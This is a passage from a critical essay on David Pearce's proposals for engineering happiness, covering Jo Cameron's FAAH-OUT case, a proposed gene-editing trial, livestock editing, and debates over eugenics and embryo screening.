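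She had also burned and cut herself many times without noticing, and often smelled her burning flesh before she knew anything was wrong. People without Nav1.7 cannot smell, so they lack this important backup. Accounts differ on how serious her injuries were. *Profile: The Far Out Initiative*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a group inspired by her case, mentions only very mild stove accidents and says that her wounds heal without scars. Cameron herself reported quick healing and little scarring, but the doctors who examined her saw multiple scars on her arms and the backs of her hands.

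The geneticists first sequenced the protein-coding DNA of Cameron, her mother and her two children, and found nothing likely to explain her condition. They then searched for larger deletions and found about 8,000 letters of DNA missing from one of her copies of chromosome 1. The missing stretch begins just beyond the gene FAAH, whose enzyme breaks down anandamide, a molecule the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. It includes the start of a neighbouring gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. Researchers had thought FAAH-OUT was a pseudogene, a defunct copy of a working gene. Cameron also has a common variant of FAAH itself that makes the enzyme less active.

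Cameron's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related molecules that the enzyme FAAH also breaks down. Her level of a similar molecule, broken down mostly by other enzymes, was nearly normal. This pattern suggests weak FAAH activity, though the evidence is only two measurements from one patient.

Cameron's son, who reports being somewhat insensitive to pain, has the FAAH-OUT deletion but not the weak FAAH variant. Because she passed on only one of the two changes, they almost certainly lie on different copies of her chromosome 1. One of her FAAH genes sits beside the deletion and the other makes a weaker enzyme, so both are impaired, which helps to explain her condition. Her son has one impaired copy and one normal one.

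### Whether the deletion explains her condition

Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, tested how the deletion might affect FAAH. They cut the same stretch from one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, and the cells made about half as much FAAH messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that cells use to make protein. The missing stretch contains a switch that normally boosts FAAH. Chemical tags called methyl groups tend to shut a gene down when they attach to its start. Without the switch, and with less RNA from FAAH-OUT, the tagged share at the start of FAAH rose from about 40% to 65%.

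This is good evidence that the deletion weakens FAAH, but the link between the weakened enzyme and Cameron's painlessness and good mood is much less certain. Mikaeili and colleagues also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in the other women's, and 348 were at most half as active. One of the more active genes makes BDNF, a protein linked to mood, and one of the less active ones makes a protein that captures the body's own opioids. Both changes would fit her condition. But Cameron was the only patient, so some of the differences may have causes other than the deletion, and skin cells may behave differently from nerve cells.

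Cameron's family adds only a little evidence about the deletion. Her mother and daughter lack it and feel pain normally, while her late father, who presumably passed it on, seldom needed painkillers. Any piece of DNA that Cameron got only from her father had a one in four chance of reaching her son but not her daughter, so about a quarter of what she inherited from him would fit the family's pattern as well as the deletion does.

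Studying more people with both changes would settle the matter, and there may be many of them. Habib and colleagues found a similar deletion in one Colombian man among 5,008 copies of the chromosome in a public database. He did not have the weak FAAH variant, which is found on 26% of copies, and nobody had recorded how he felt pain. If the database is representative, about one person in 10,000 has the deletion on one copy and the weak variant on the other, or about 800,000 people worldwide. One carrier is far too few for a reliable estimate, but even a tenth of that total would be 80,000 people.

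Astral Codex Ten reports that a Twitter user searched UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found a few people with both of Cameron's genetic changes, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain. The analysis was informal and the sample small. Anyone with both changes on the same copy of the chromosome would still have a normal FAAH gene on the other, and so should not resemble Cameron. Others may be resistant to pain without having reported it, since Cameron did not recognise her own condition until her sixties. Still, this is the result we would expect if the deletion did not cause Cameron's condition, and single-gene explanations of mood have a poor record. Mckenzie and colleagues list five genes as established causes of being born unable to feel pain, and neither FAAH nor FAAH-OUT is among them.

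Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have also had disappointing results. An irreversible FAAH blocker did not relieve pain from knee arthritis, and according to Mikaeili and colleagues, no FAAH blocker had reached clinical use by 2023. In a 2016 trial of another blocker, BIA 10-2474, one volunteer died and five were hospitalized. Researchers later attributed the harm to the drug's effects on other proteins, so the trial provides little evidence about the safety of low FAAH activity. Mice without the FAAH gene feel less pain than other mice but still feel some.

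The failures in adults do not rule out an effect of having weak FAAH throughout life. Mckenzie and colleagues describe a different pain gene, PRDM12. Removing it from mouse embryos impaired their sense of pain, but in one study, removing it from mature nerve cells left most responses intact. The deletion probably weakens Cameron's FAAH and may well dull her pain, but her whole condition could easily depend on something else as well.

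### Pearce's proposed trial

In *Every Child is a Genetic Experiment*, Pearce presents Cameron as evidence that a life of near-constant well-being can work. He describes her as hyperthymic, meaning that she has a lifelong cheerful temperament without mania, and says she lives in mild euphoria, although her serenity may vary. She raised two children, taught pupils with special needs and did not have to shelter herself from injury. Pearce thinks people like her are rare because relaxed mothers on the African savannah would have lost more children to predators. That danger has largely gone, and he expects artificial intelligence to manage many of the remaining dangers.

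Her life is good evidence against the idea that people need to suffer to be kind or responsible. Astral Codex Ten adds that she attends protests and cries at sad films. Her case is weaker evidence for gradients of bliss. Questionnaires about anxiety and depression count symptoms, so a score of zero doesn't show that she felt wonderful. When she burned herself, she often noticed by the smell. Pearce says that any change to people's moods must preserve their sensitivity to good and bad events, but Cameron seems to have lost much of the warning signal for burns rather than kept it in a more pleasant form.

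Pearce asks whether scientists should run a large controlled trial of gene-edited babies. Some would have both of Cameron's mutations, others would have "a single FAAH mutation like her son", and a control group would have neither. If the first two groups did well, the controls and eventually everyone else could have gene therapy to catch up.

Her son does not have the weak FAAH variant, and the mistake affects the design. A group with only that variant would be pointless, because a large share of people already have it. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* (2023) describes a study of pain and breast cancer surgery in which 452 of 923 women had at least one copy. The 72 with two copies reported less pain from cold than the others. To match her son, researchers would have to give babies only the deletion.

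The promise of later gene therapy for the controls is also doubtful. The therapy would not help them if weak FAAH works only when it is present from conception. If it works just as well in adults, the failure of the drugs is stronger evidence against the whole idea.

Pearce expects critics to object that the babies could not consent. He replies that all babies are "unique and untested genetic experiments", that no ethics committee approved any of them, and that having a child always means creating some suffering. He argues that people already accept genetic experiments unless they think having children is wrong, so the only question is whether to run them more responsibly. He compares gene editing to the help writers get from editors.

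Pearce is right that consent cannot settle the matter, because no child, edited or not, agrees to be conceived. But when patients cannot consent to research, ethics committees also ask how the risks compare with the benefits to those patients, and whether researchers could learn the same thing more safely. Ordinary conception mixes variants that mostly already exist in healthy adults, and we know roughly from long experience how the children turn out. Edited children would face the same chance mixing of genes, plus the risks of editing errors and of a combination whose benefits researchers have described in one woman.

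The reply would also justify harmful edits, because if the randomness of conception were enough to permit this trial, it would permit any edit. Pearce needs evidence that these children would probably do better than their unedited siblings. He calls for exhaustive research into what could go wrong, and much of it would not require editing anybody. Scientists could find people who already have the deletion, with and without the weak variant, test their pain, mood and memory, and record their injuries. Older carriers would be especially useful, because a trial of children would take decades to reveal problems like Cameron's painless hip, which needed replacing at 65.

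### From people to livestock

Some of Pearce's supporters have tried to put Cameron's case to practical use. Michael Sparks founded the Far Out Initiative in early 2023 to explore FAAH-OUT, and recruited the neurobiologist Marcin Kowrygo to lead it. When Astral Codex Ten profiled the group, it had ten members, seven of them unpaid, and funds in the very low six figures. It first hoped to give adults a temporary version of Cameron's mutation using minicircles, small rings of DNA given through a drip. But minicircles enter few cells and would not easily reach the brain.

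Kowrygo then turned to livestock, because the law allows gene editing in animals. He hoped that farmers would want cows and chickens that could not suffer, and that success would fund a return to work on humans. This fits Pearce's wish to end the suffering of other animals, but the evidence suggests only that edited livestock might suffer less. Mikaeili and colleagues found that cutting the matching switch from mouse cells reduced FAAH activity by about 30%, and even mice with no FAAH gene still feel pain. Reducing suffering in livestock could still matter a great deal, given how many there are. Kowrygo told Astral Codex Ten that the UK Biobank result worried him, and that he had other low-suffering genotypes in reserve.

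In 2026 Pearce wrote on HedWeb that "a few" other extreme hyperthymics had come forward, and that he hoped their close relatives would have their genomes sequenced. He suspects that many more, like Cameron, assume that everyone feels as they do. He also listed about a dozen genes that might be modified to make unpleasant experience trivial, though he acknowledged that side effects and the number of genes involved are huge challenges. The list includes FAAH-OUT, but also COMT and the serotonin transporter gene, whose supposed effects on mood largely disappeared in bigger samples.

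Sequencing relatives is a sensible way to find candidate variants, since one that affects happiness should be more common among the cheerful members of a family. But people who volunteer because they are unusually happy will all carry many rare variants by chance. A fairer test would take everyone in a large database who has a given variant and measure how happy they are and how much pain they feel.

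## The charge of eugenics and Pearce's replies

Even if researchers found gene variants that reliably made people happier, many critics would call choosing them for a child eugenics. Francis Galton started the modern eugenics movement in the nineteenth century to breed better humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), American eugenicists held county-fair contests for "fitter families" and had people they considered unfit sterilised, often by force. Involuntary sterilisation officially continued in some US states until the late 1970s. The Nazis killed disabled people and psychiatric patients, and went on to murder about six million Jews in the name of Germany's health.

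Pearce openly uses the word "eugenics". In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce (2021) linked to his site eugenics.org and remarked that "the nettle must be grasped", since someone was bound to bring the subject up. *Transhumanist Eugenics*, a set of his slides, proposes offering embryo screening, genetic counselling and gene therapy to all prospective parents. He also calls today's reproduction "dysgenic" because it spreads suffering, whereas older eugenicists used the term for a supposed decline in intelligence.

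Critics fear that governments will again decide who may have children, or that parents' separate choices will make people more alike even if governments stay out. They also expect the rich to buy advantages for their children. The harshest accusation comes from Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023), which argues that disabled people have a culture worth protecting and that trying to eliminate disability is in effect cultural genocide.

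### Purpose, openness and cost

Pearce accepts that the horrors of the twentieth century could happen again, though he thinks it unlikely. In the essay on BLTC's site, he sees a fundamental difference between eugenics for individual well-being and eugenics for the supposed benefit of a class, race or nation.

The difference is real, but a kind purpose has been a poor safeguard. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay that defends parents' freedom to choose embryos, lists the many goals of historical eugenicists, from racial purity to sparing unborn children from illness. When genetics showed that sterilisation would barely affect the gene pool, some advocates continued to defend it, now as a way to save society the cost of caring for unwanted children. Pearce sometimes gives a social reason too. In The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), he argues that rewriting genomes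 would be cost-effective because depression costs the world economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

It is also unclear who benefits. Editing an embryo might make the resulting child better off, but choosing a different embryo produces a different child, so nobody is better off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it raises the question of whether parents who choose badly have harmed anyone.

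Pearce's second reason for optimism is the internet. Twentieth-century dictatorships depended on censorship and a state monopoly of information, which he thinks are now much harder to maintain. This is a weak reply, because eugenics was popular in democracies such as the United States and Britain, where people were free to read about it. Hundreds of universities taught it. The Catholic Church and some liberals objected on moral grounds, but *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* describes little other moral opposition.

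Pearce has a better answer to the fear that parents will compete to give their children an edge, which is that a happy child benefits however happy everyone else is. Height, by contrast, is largely a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than other people. If most parents choose taller children, no child gains an advantage, and everyone may get the health problems that come with great height. Pearce suspects that intelligence may be partly positional too.

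If cheerful children are more likely to succeed, as Pearce expects, happiness can still bring a positional advantage, because not everybody can come first. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that being somewhat happier than is now normal could become so common that people would practically need it to take part in society as equals. Someone as happy as an ordinary person today might then struggle to find work. Agar still thinks a liberal state should not make the enhancement compulsory, since an ordinary temperament is not a disease.

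Pearce answers the objection about unequal access by predicting that prices will fall. He put the cost of sequencing a genome at $200,000 in December 2008, and later added that it had dropped to about $1,000 by 2015. He compares genetic services to mobile phones, which spread quickly through poor parts of Africa, and to recorded music, which any number of people can enjoy at once.

Pearce was right about the cost of sequencing, but parents who want to choose an embryo also need IVF, which is hard on the woman's body and still expensive after several decades. His slides propose offering screening to everyone, but health services have better uses for the money while the gain in happiness is a fraction of a point out of ten. Because the gain is so small, the rich can't buy much extra happiness for their children yet. Unequal access will matter more if the technology improves.

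### The exchange with Nicholas Agar

Agar supports parents' right to enhance their children but denies that they have a duty to make them as happy as possible. Pearce's 2009 reply, an essay now online as BLTC's *Liberal Eugenics?*, quotes two passages from Agar's book.

In the first, Agar objects to "monism", the view that there is one best kind of human life. His examples are the Nazis' racial ideal and, as a less objectionable case, hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the best life has the most pleasure and the least suffering. He thinks both leave parents no meaningful choice about enhancement.

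Pearce calls the comparison unfair, because the SS was meant to exclude people and he wants happiness for everyone. He then borrows Agar's method of judging an unfamiliar practice by a similar one about which we already have confident moral views, and picks physical health as the similar case. He argues that healthy people all lack disease, yet can lead more varied lives than sick people, and that no decent parent would give a child occasional nerve pain for the sake of variety. Pearce concludes that parents should not pass on a tendency to psychological distress either.

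The analogy works well for severe depression, which narrows a person's life much as a physical illness does. Pearce adds that raising mood tends to make people enjoy a wider range of things. He thinks the bigger risk is too much variety, in the form of manic thrill-seeking.

Pearce's argument works less well when he moves from preventing illness to maximising well-being. Most people think parents must get treatment for a sick child, but few think they must make a healthy child feel as fit as an Olympic athlete. Pearce thinks they must, once the technology allows it. He cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", a standard hardly anybody meets.

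Temperament also affects what people value. Agar points out in his second passage that someone a geneticist calls anxious, depressed, angry and hostile may strike others as cautious, sombre, sceptical and intolerant of fools. Making a sceptic much more cheerful might end her scepticism, while curing her bad back would not. Pearce said in 2014 that people could raise their set-points and keep whatever values they hold most dear. Yet in his reply to Agar he writes that engineered mental health "lays down the biological underpinnings of our sense of what matters". If so, parents who choose a child's set-point also influence the child's values.

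The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Liberalism and Eugenics* (2010) that even physical health does not suit every way of life. Some deaf people value belonging to Deaf culture, which has its own language and institutions, and would not want to hear. Someone who admires fortitude and sacrifice may need some suffering to practise them. Sparrow directed these examples at Agar, who wanted to allow only changes that would help a child whatever life the child chose. They also count against Pearce's claim that happiness leaves every way of life open. Pearce could reasonably reply that parents should not make a child suffer just because the child might grow up to admire fortitude.

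In his second passage, Agar also objects that a duty to maximise happiness slights the "perfectly worthwhile lives" of troubled people. Pearce answers that the question is what parents give up by creating such a life. The world can't hold unlimited numbers of people, so he thinks parents who could have either an anxious, hostile child or a very happy one should choose the happy one. He adds that this would be no excuse to treat unhappy people as second-class citizens, and makes it more urgent to help them.

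This mostly answers Agar, since people can hope that their children escape their own troubles without thinking less of themselves. But Pearce compares two lives whose outcomes are known, while real parents would compare risks. He writes that anxious depressives, unlike deaf people, are "guaranteed a low quality of life". No known set of genes guarantees depression. The average lifetime risk is about 15%, so even parents who rejected an embryo with double that risk would probably be rejecting somebody who would never have become depressed.

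### From parental choice to state control

In his reply to Agar, Pearce says that no "liberal-minded democrat" would force people to be healthy or happy. Yet he predicts in the same essay that creating children with today's ordinary human genes may eventually count as child abuse. As scientists learn more about the genetics of misery, Pearce thinks society may feel compelled to protect future children from parents who make bad genetic choices or decline to choose. He compares this to protecting children whose Jehovah's Witness parents refuse them life-saving blood transfusions. In 2014 he added that "top-down medical paternalism" might help raise set-points.

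These views are more consistent than they look. Pearce appeals to John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If passing on genes for distress harms the child, the state could stop parents from doing it without forcing anyone to be happy. But then Pearce's assurance protects people's choices about their own moods and gives them little protection when they decide to have children.

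Pearce predicts much tighter control of reproduction once people stop ageing and the Earth fills up. The state might have to put everyone on long-acting contraception from an early age. He calls this prediction "truly sinister", compares it uneasily with China's limits on births, and hopes that democracies would keep the power in check. He considers reducing people's desire for children instead, but worries that anyone who kept the desire and cheated would have more descendants. He also suggests that the intrusion need not feel distressing, since people would no longer suffer as we do. I expect this would make abuse harder to resist, because distress is one of the main reasons people protest.

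Pearce forecasts this without recommending it, but the end of suffering he predicts depends on births becoming rare, which would probably require the state to control them. The state would at first control only the number of children, but a government that already licensed births could easily add genetic conditions.

Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a duty to select the child with the best prospects, a principle he calls Procreative Beneficence and which Genotopia dates to 2001. He means this as a moral duty only. In his view, the state may encourage parents to fulfil it but should not force them.

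Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris, who holds a similar view, cannot easily stop there. In any given environment, one genome will nearly always be best for a child's welfare. If parents must maximise that welfare, they should all want that genome, even if they have to use another couple's embryo. In a racist and sexist society, they would have to prefer white boys. People who accept the duty should also campaign for others to fulfil it, as the old eugenics societies did. And if rights matter only because they promote welfare, a large enough gain in welfare could justify overriding them.

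Savulescu and Harris can reply that parents who choose a less happy embryo harm nobody, because that child would not otherwise exist. Sparrow answers that governments already jail polluters to protect future generations, even though environmental decisions also affect who is born. He adds that children with lower welfare may need support from taxpayers, so parents' choices can impose costs on people who already exist.

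Sparrow does not discuss Pearce, but much of his argument applies to Pearce's proposal. Sparrow treats a population engineered for contentment as an unwelcome consequence of the duty, while Pearce welcomes it. Pearce also gives up the defence that nobody is harmed, because he says a bad genetic choice can harm a child as much as abuse does. That claim is wrong about choosing between embryos, though it could be true of refusing to edit one.

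The point about prejudice applies less to Pearce's proposal in the long run. If people's happiness hardly depended on how others treated them, parents would have little reason to choose a child's skin colour to protect the child from racism. Until then, they would face the same pressures as the parents Savulescu discusses.

Pearce could still defend reproductive freedom as a rule that prevents suffering, because forced eugenics has done so much harm. He reasons this way elsewhere. As a negative utilitarian, he gives priority to reducing suffering, but he still wants the law to treat life as sacred. This defence is strong today because screening adds so little happiness that coercion would clearly do more harm than good. The defence would weaken as the technology improved, and Pearce expects the eventual gains to be enormous.

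### Traits that parents might remove

Pearce raises the possibility that parents' choices will remove some kinds of people. Even parents with no prejudice against gay people might avoid having a gay child because they expect others to mistreat the child. If so, he thinks genes that make people more likely to be gay could die out, though gay couples might choose to pass them on. Agar would forbid parents to select against traits that are harmful only because of prejudice, since such selection reinforces the prejudice. Savulescu would let parents choose and would try to change society instead.

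Bipolar disorder and autism raise a different problem. Bipolar disorder may be linked to creativity, and Pearce notes that Newton, Einstein and Dirac met many of the criteria for Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. Diagnosing dead scientists is speculative, but parents can already make part of this choice. Orchid's risk scores cover bipolar disorder, according to Slashdot's *Inside the Silicon Valley Push to Breed Super-Babies*, and its sequencing can detect some new mutations involved in autism, according to Astral Codex Ten.

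In all three cases, Pearce's main reason for regret is what these people and their relatives have contributed to society. That fits badly with his claim to practise eugenics for the individual's sake. Sparrow likewise argues against Savulescu that anyone who sacrifices a child's well-being for a social goal such as diversity is returning to the old eugenics. A better reason for caution would be that many autistic people value their lives as they are. The philosopher Jonathan Glover suggests that Asperger's syndrome is not a disability for someone who prefers to have it.

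Uniformity could also cause biological harm. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, although two copies cause disease. Pearce thinks some psychological traits may work similarly, but says this is unproven.

Disability rights critics object to selection even when it has no such drawbacks. Many argue that screening out a condition tells people who have it that they should not have been born. Defenders reply that parents can value disabled people while hoping to avoid a disability, but people who see their disability as central to who they are find this hard to accept. Other critics don't object to screening itself but think that parents choose out of ignorance and prejudice. The philosopher Chris Kaposy, for example, argues that parents often underestimate how good life with Down syndrome can be.

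Pearce's focus on happiness supports these critics more than they might expect. One of his slides quotes a report that most people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, score as high for happiness as other people. If that is right, a parent who cared only about happiness would have little reason to screen out many physical disabilities. The same focus gives much less support to people with depression or anxiety, because Pearce wants to remove low mood.

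### The dispute over screening companies

Until recently, the main embryo screening companies only helped parents lower their children's risk of disease. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how parents with a family history of schizophrenia, for instance, might use such tests to reduce their child's risk. Genomic Prediction and Orchid refused to let customers select for traits such as height or IQ, but Nucleus then began to offer this. Quillette's *Embryo Selection* (2025) reports that venture capitalists have invested heavily in the field.

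The psychologist Eric Turkheimer mocks the companies' preferred language in the title of his essay, *The New Eugenics Companies*. He singles out Herasight for employing the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, whom he calls an open advocate of eugenics. Anomaly published the article "Defending Eugenics" in 2018. In Free Radicals' *Selecting the Superman?*, he predicts that embryo selection will become normal through a "preference cascade", in which people become willing to do something once they see others doing it.

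Martschenko and Trejo (2026) warn of a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots, as in the film *Gattaca*. They quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who said that people would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. A better chance of admission is the kind of positional advantage Pearce warns about, since MIT would not have more places if more parents took the test.

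Some defenders of screening want rules to prevent abuse. The Hastings Center published an ethical case for selecting the embryo with the best chance of a healthy life, together with a call for regulation. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that banning coercion is not enough. If a government paid only light-skinned people to have children, it would force nobody, but the policy would still be wrong. The essay traces the abuses of eugenics to the belief that one list of good and bad traits applies to everyone. It proposes that parents decide for themselves with as little government involvement in their decisions as possible, supported by unbiased counselling, privacy, laws against genetic discrimination and limits on monopolies.

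By this standard Pearce is closer to the old eugenicists than he would like, because he believes that one trait, a low hedonic set-point, is bad for everyone. He also encourages the social pressure that the essay opposes. He expects choosing a child's genes to become "the badge of responsible parenthood", writes of "feckless teenagers" having unplanned babies, and calls the genes for unpleasant feelings "malware". He offers no comparable protection for parents who refuse to choose, and says the rules that will govern all this "can scarcely be guessed".
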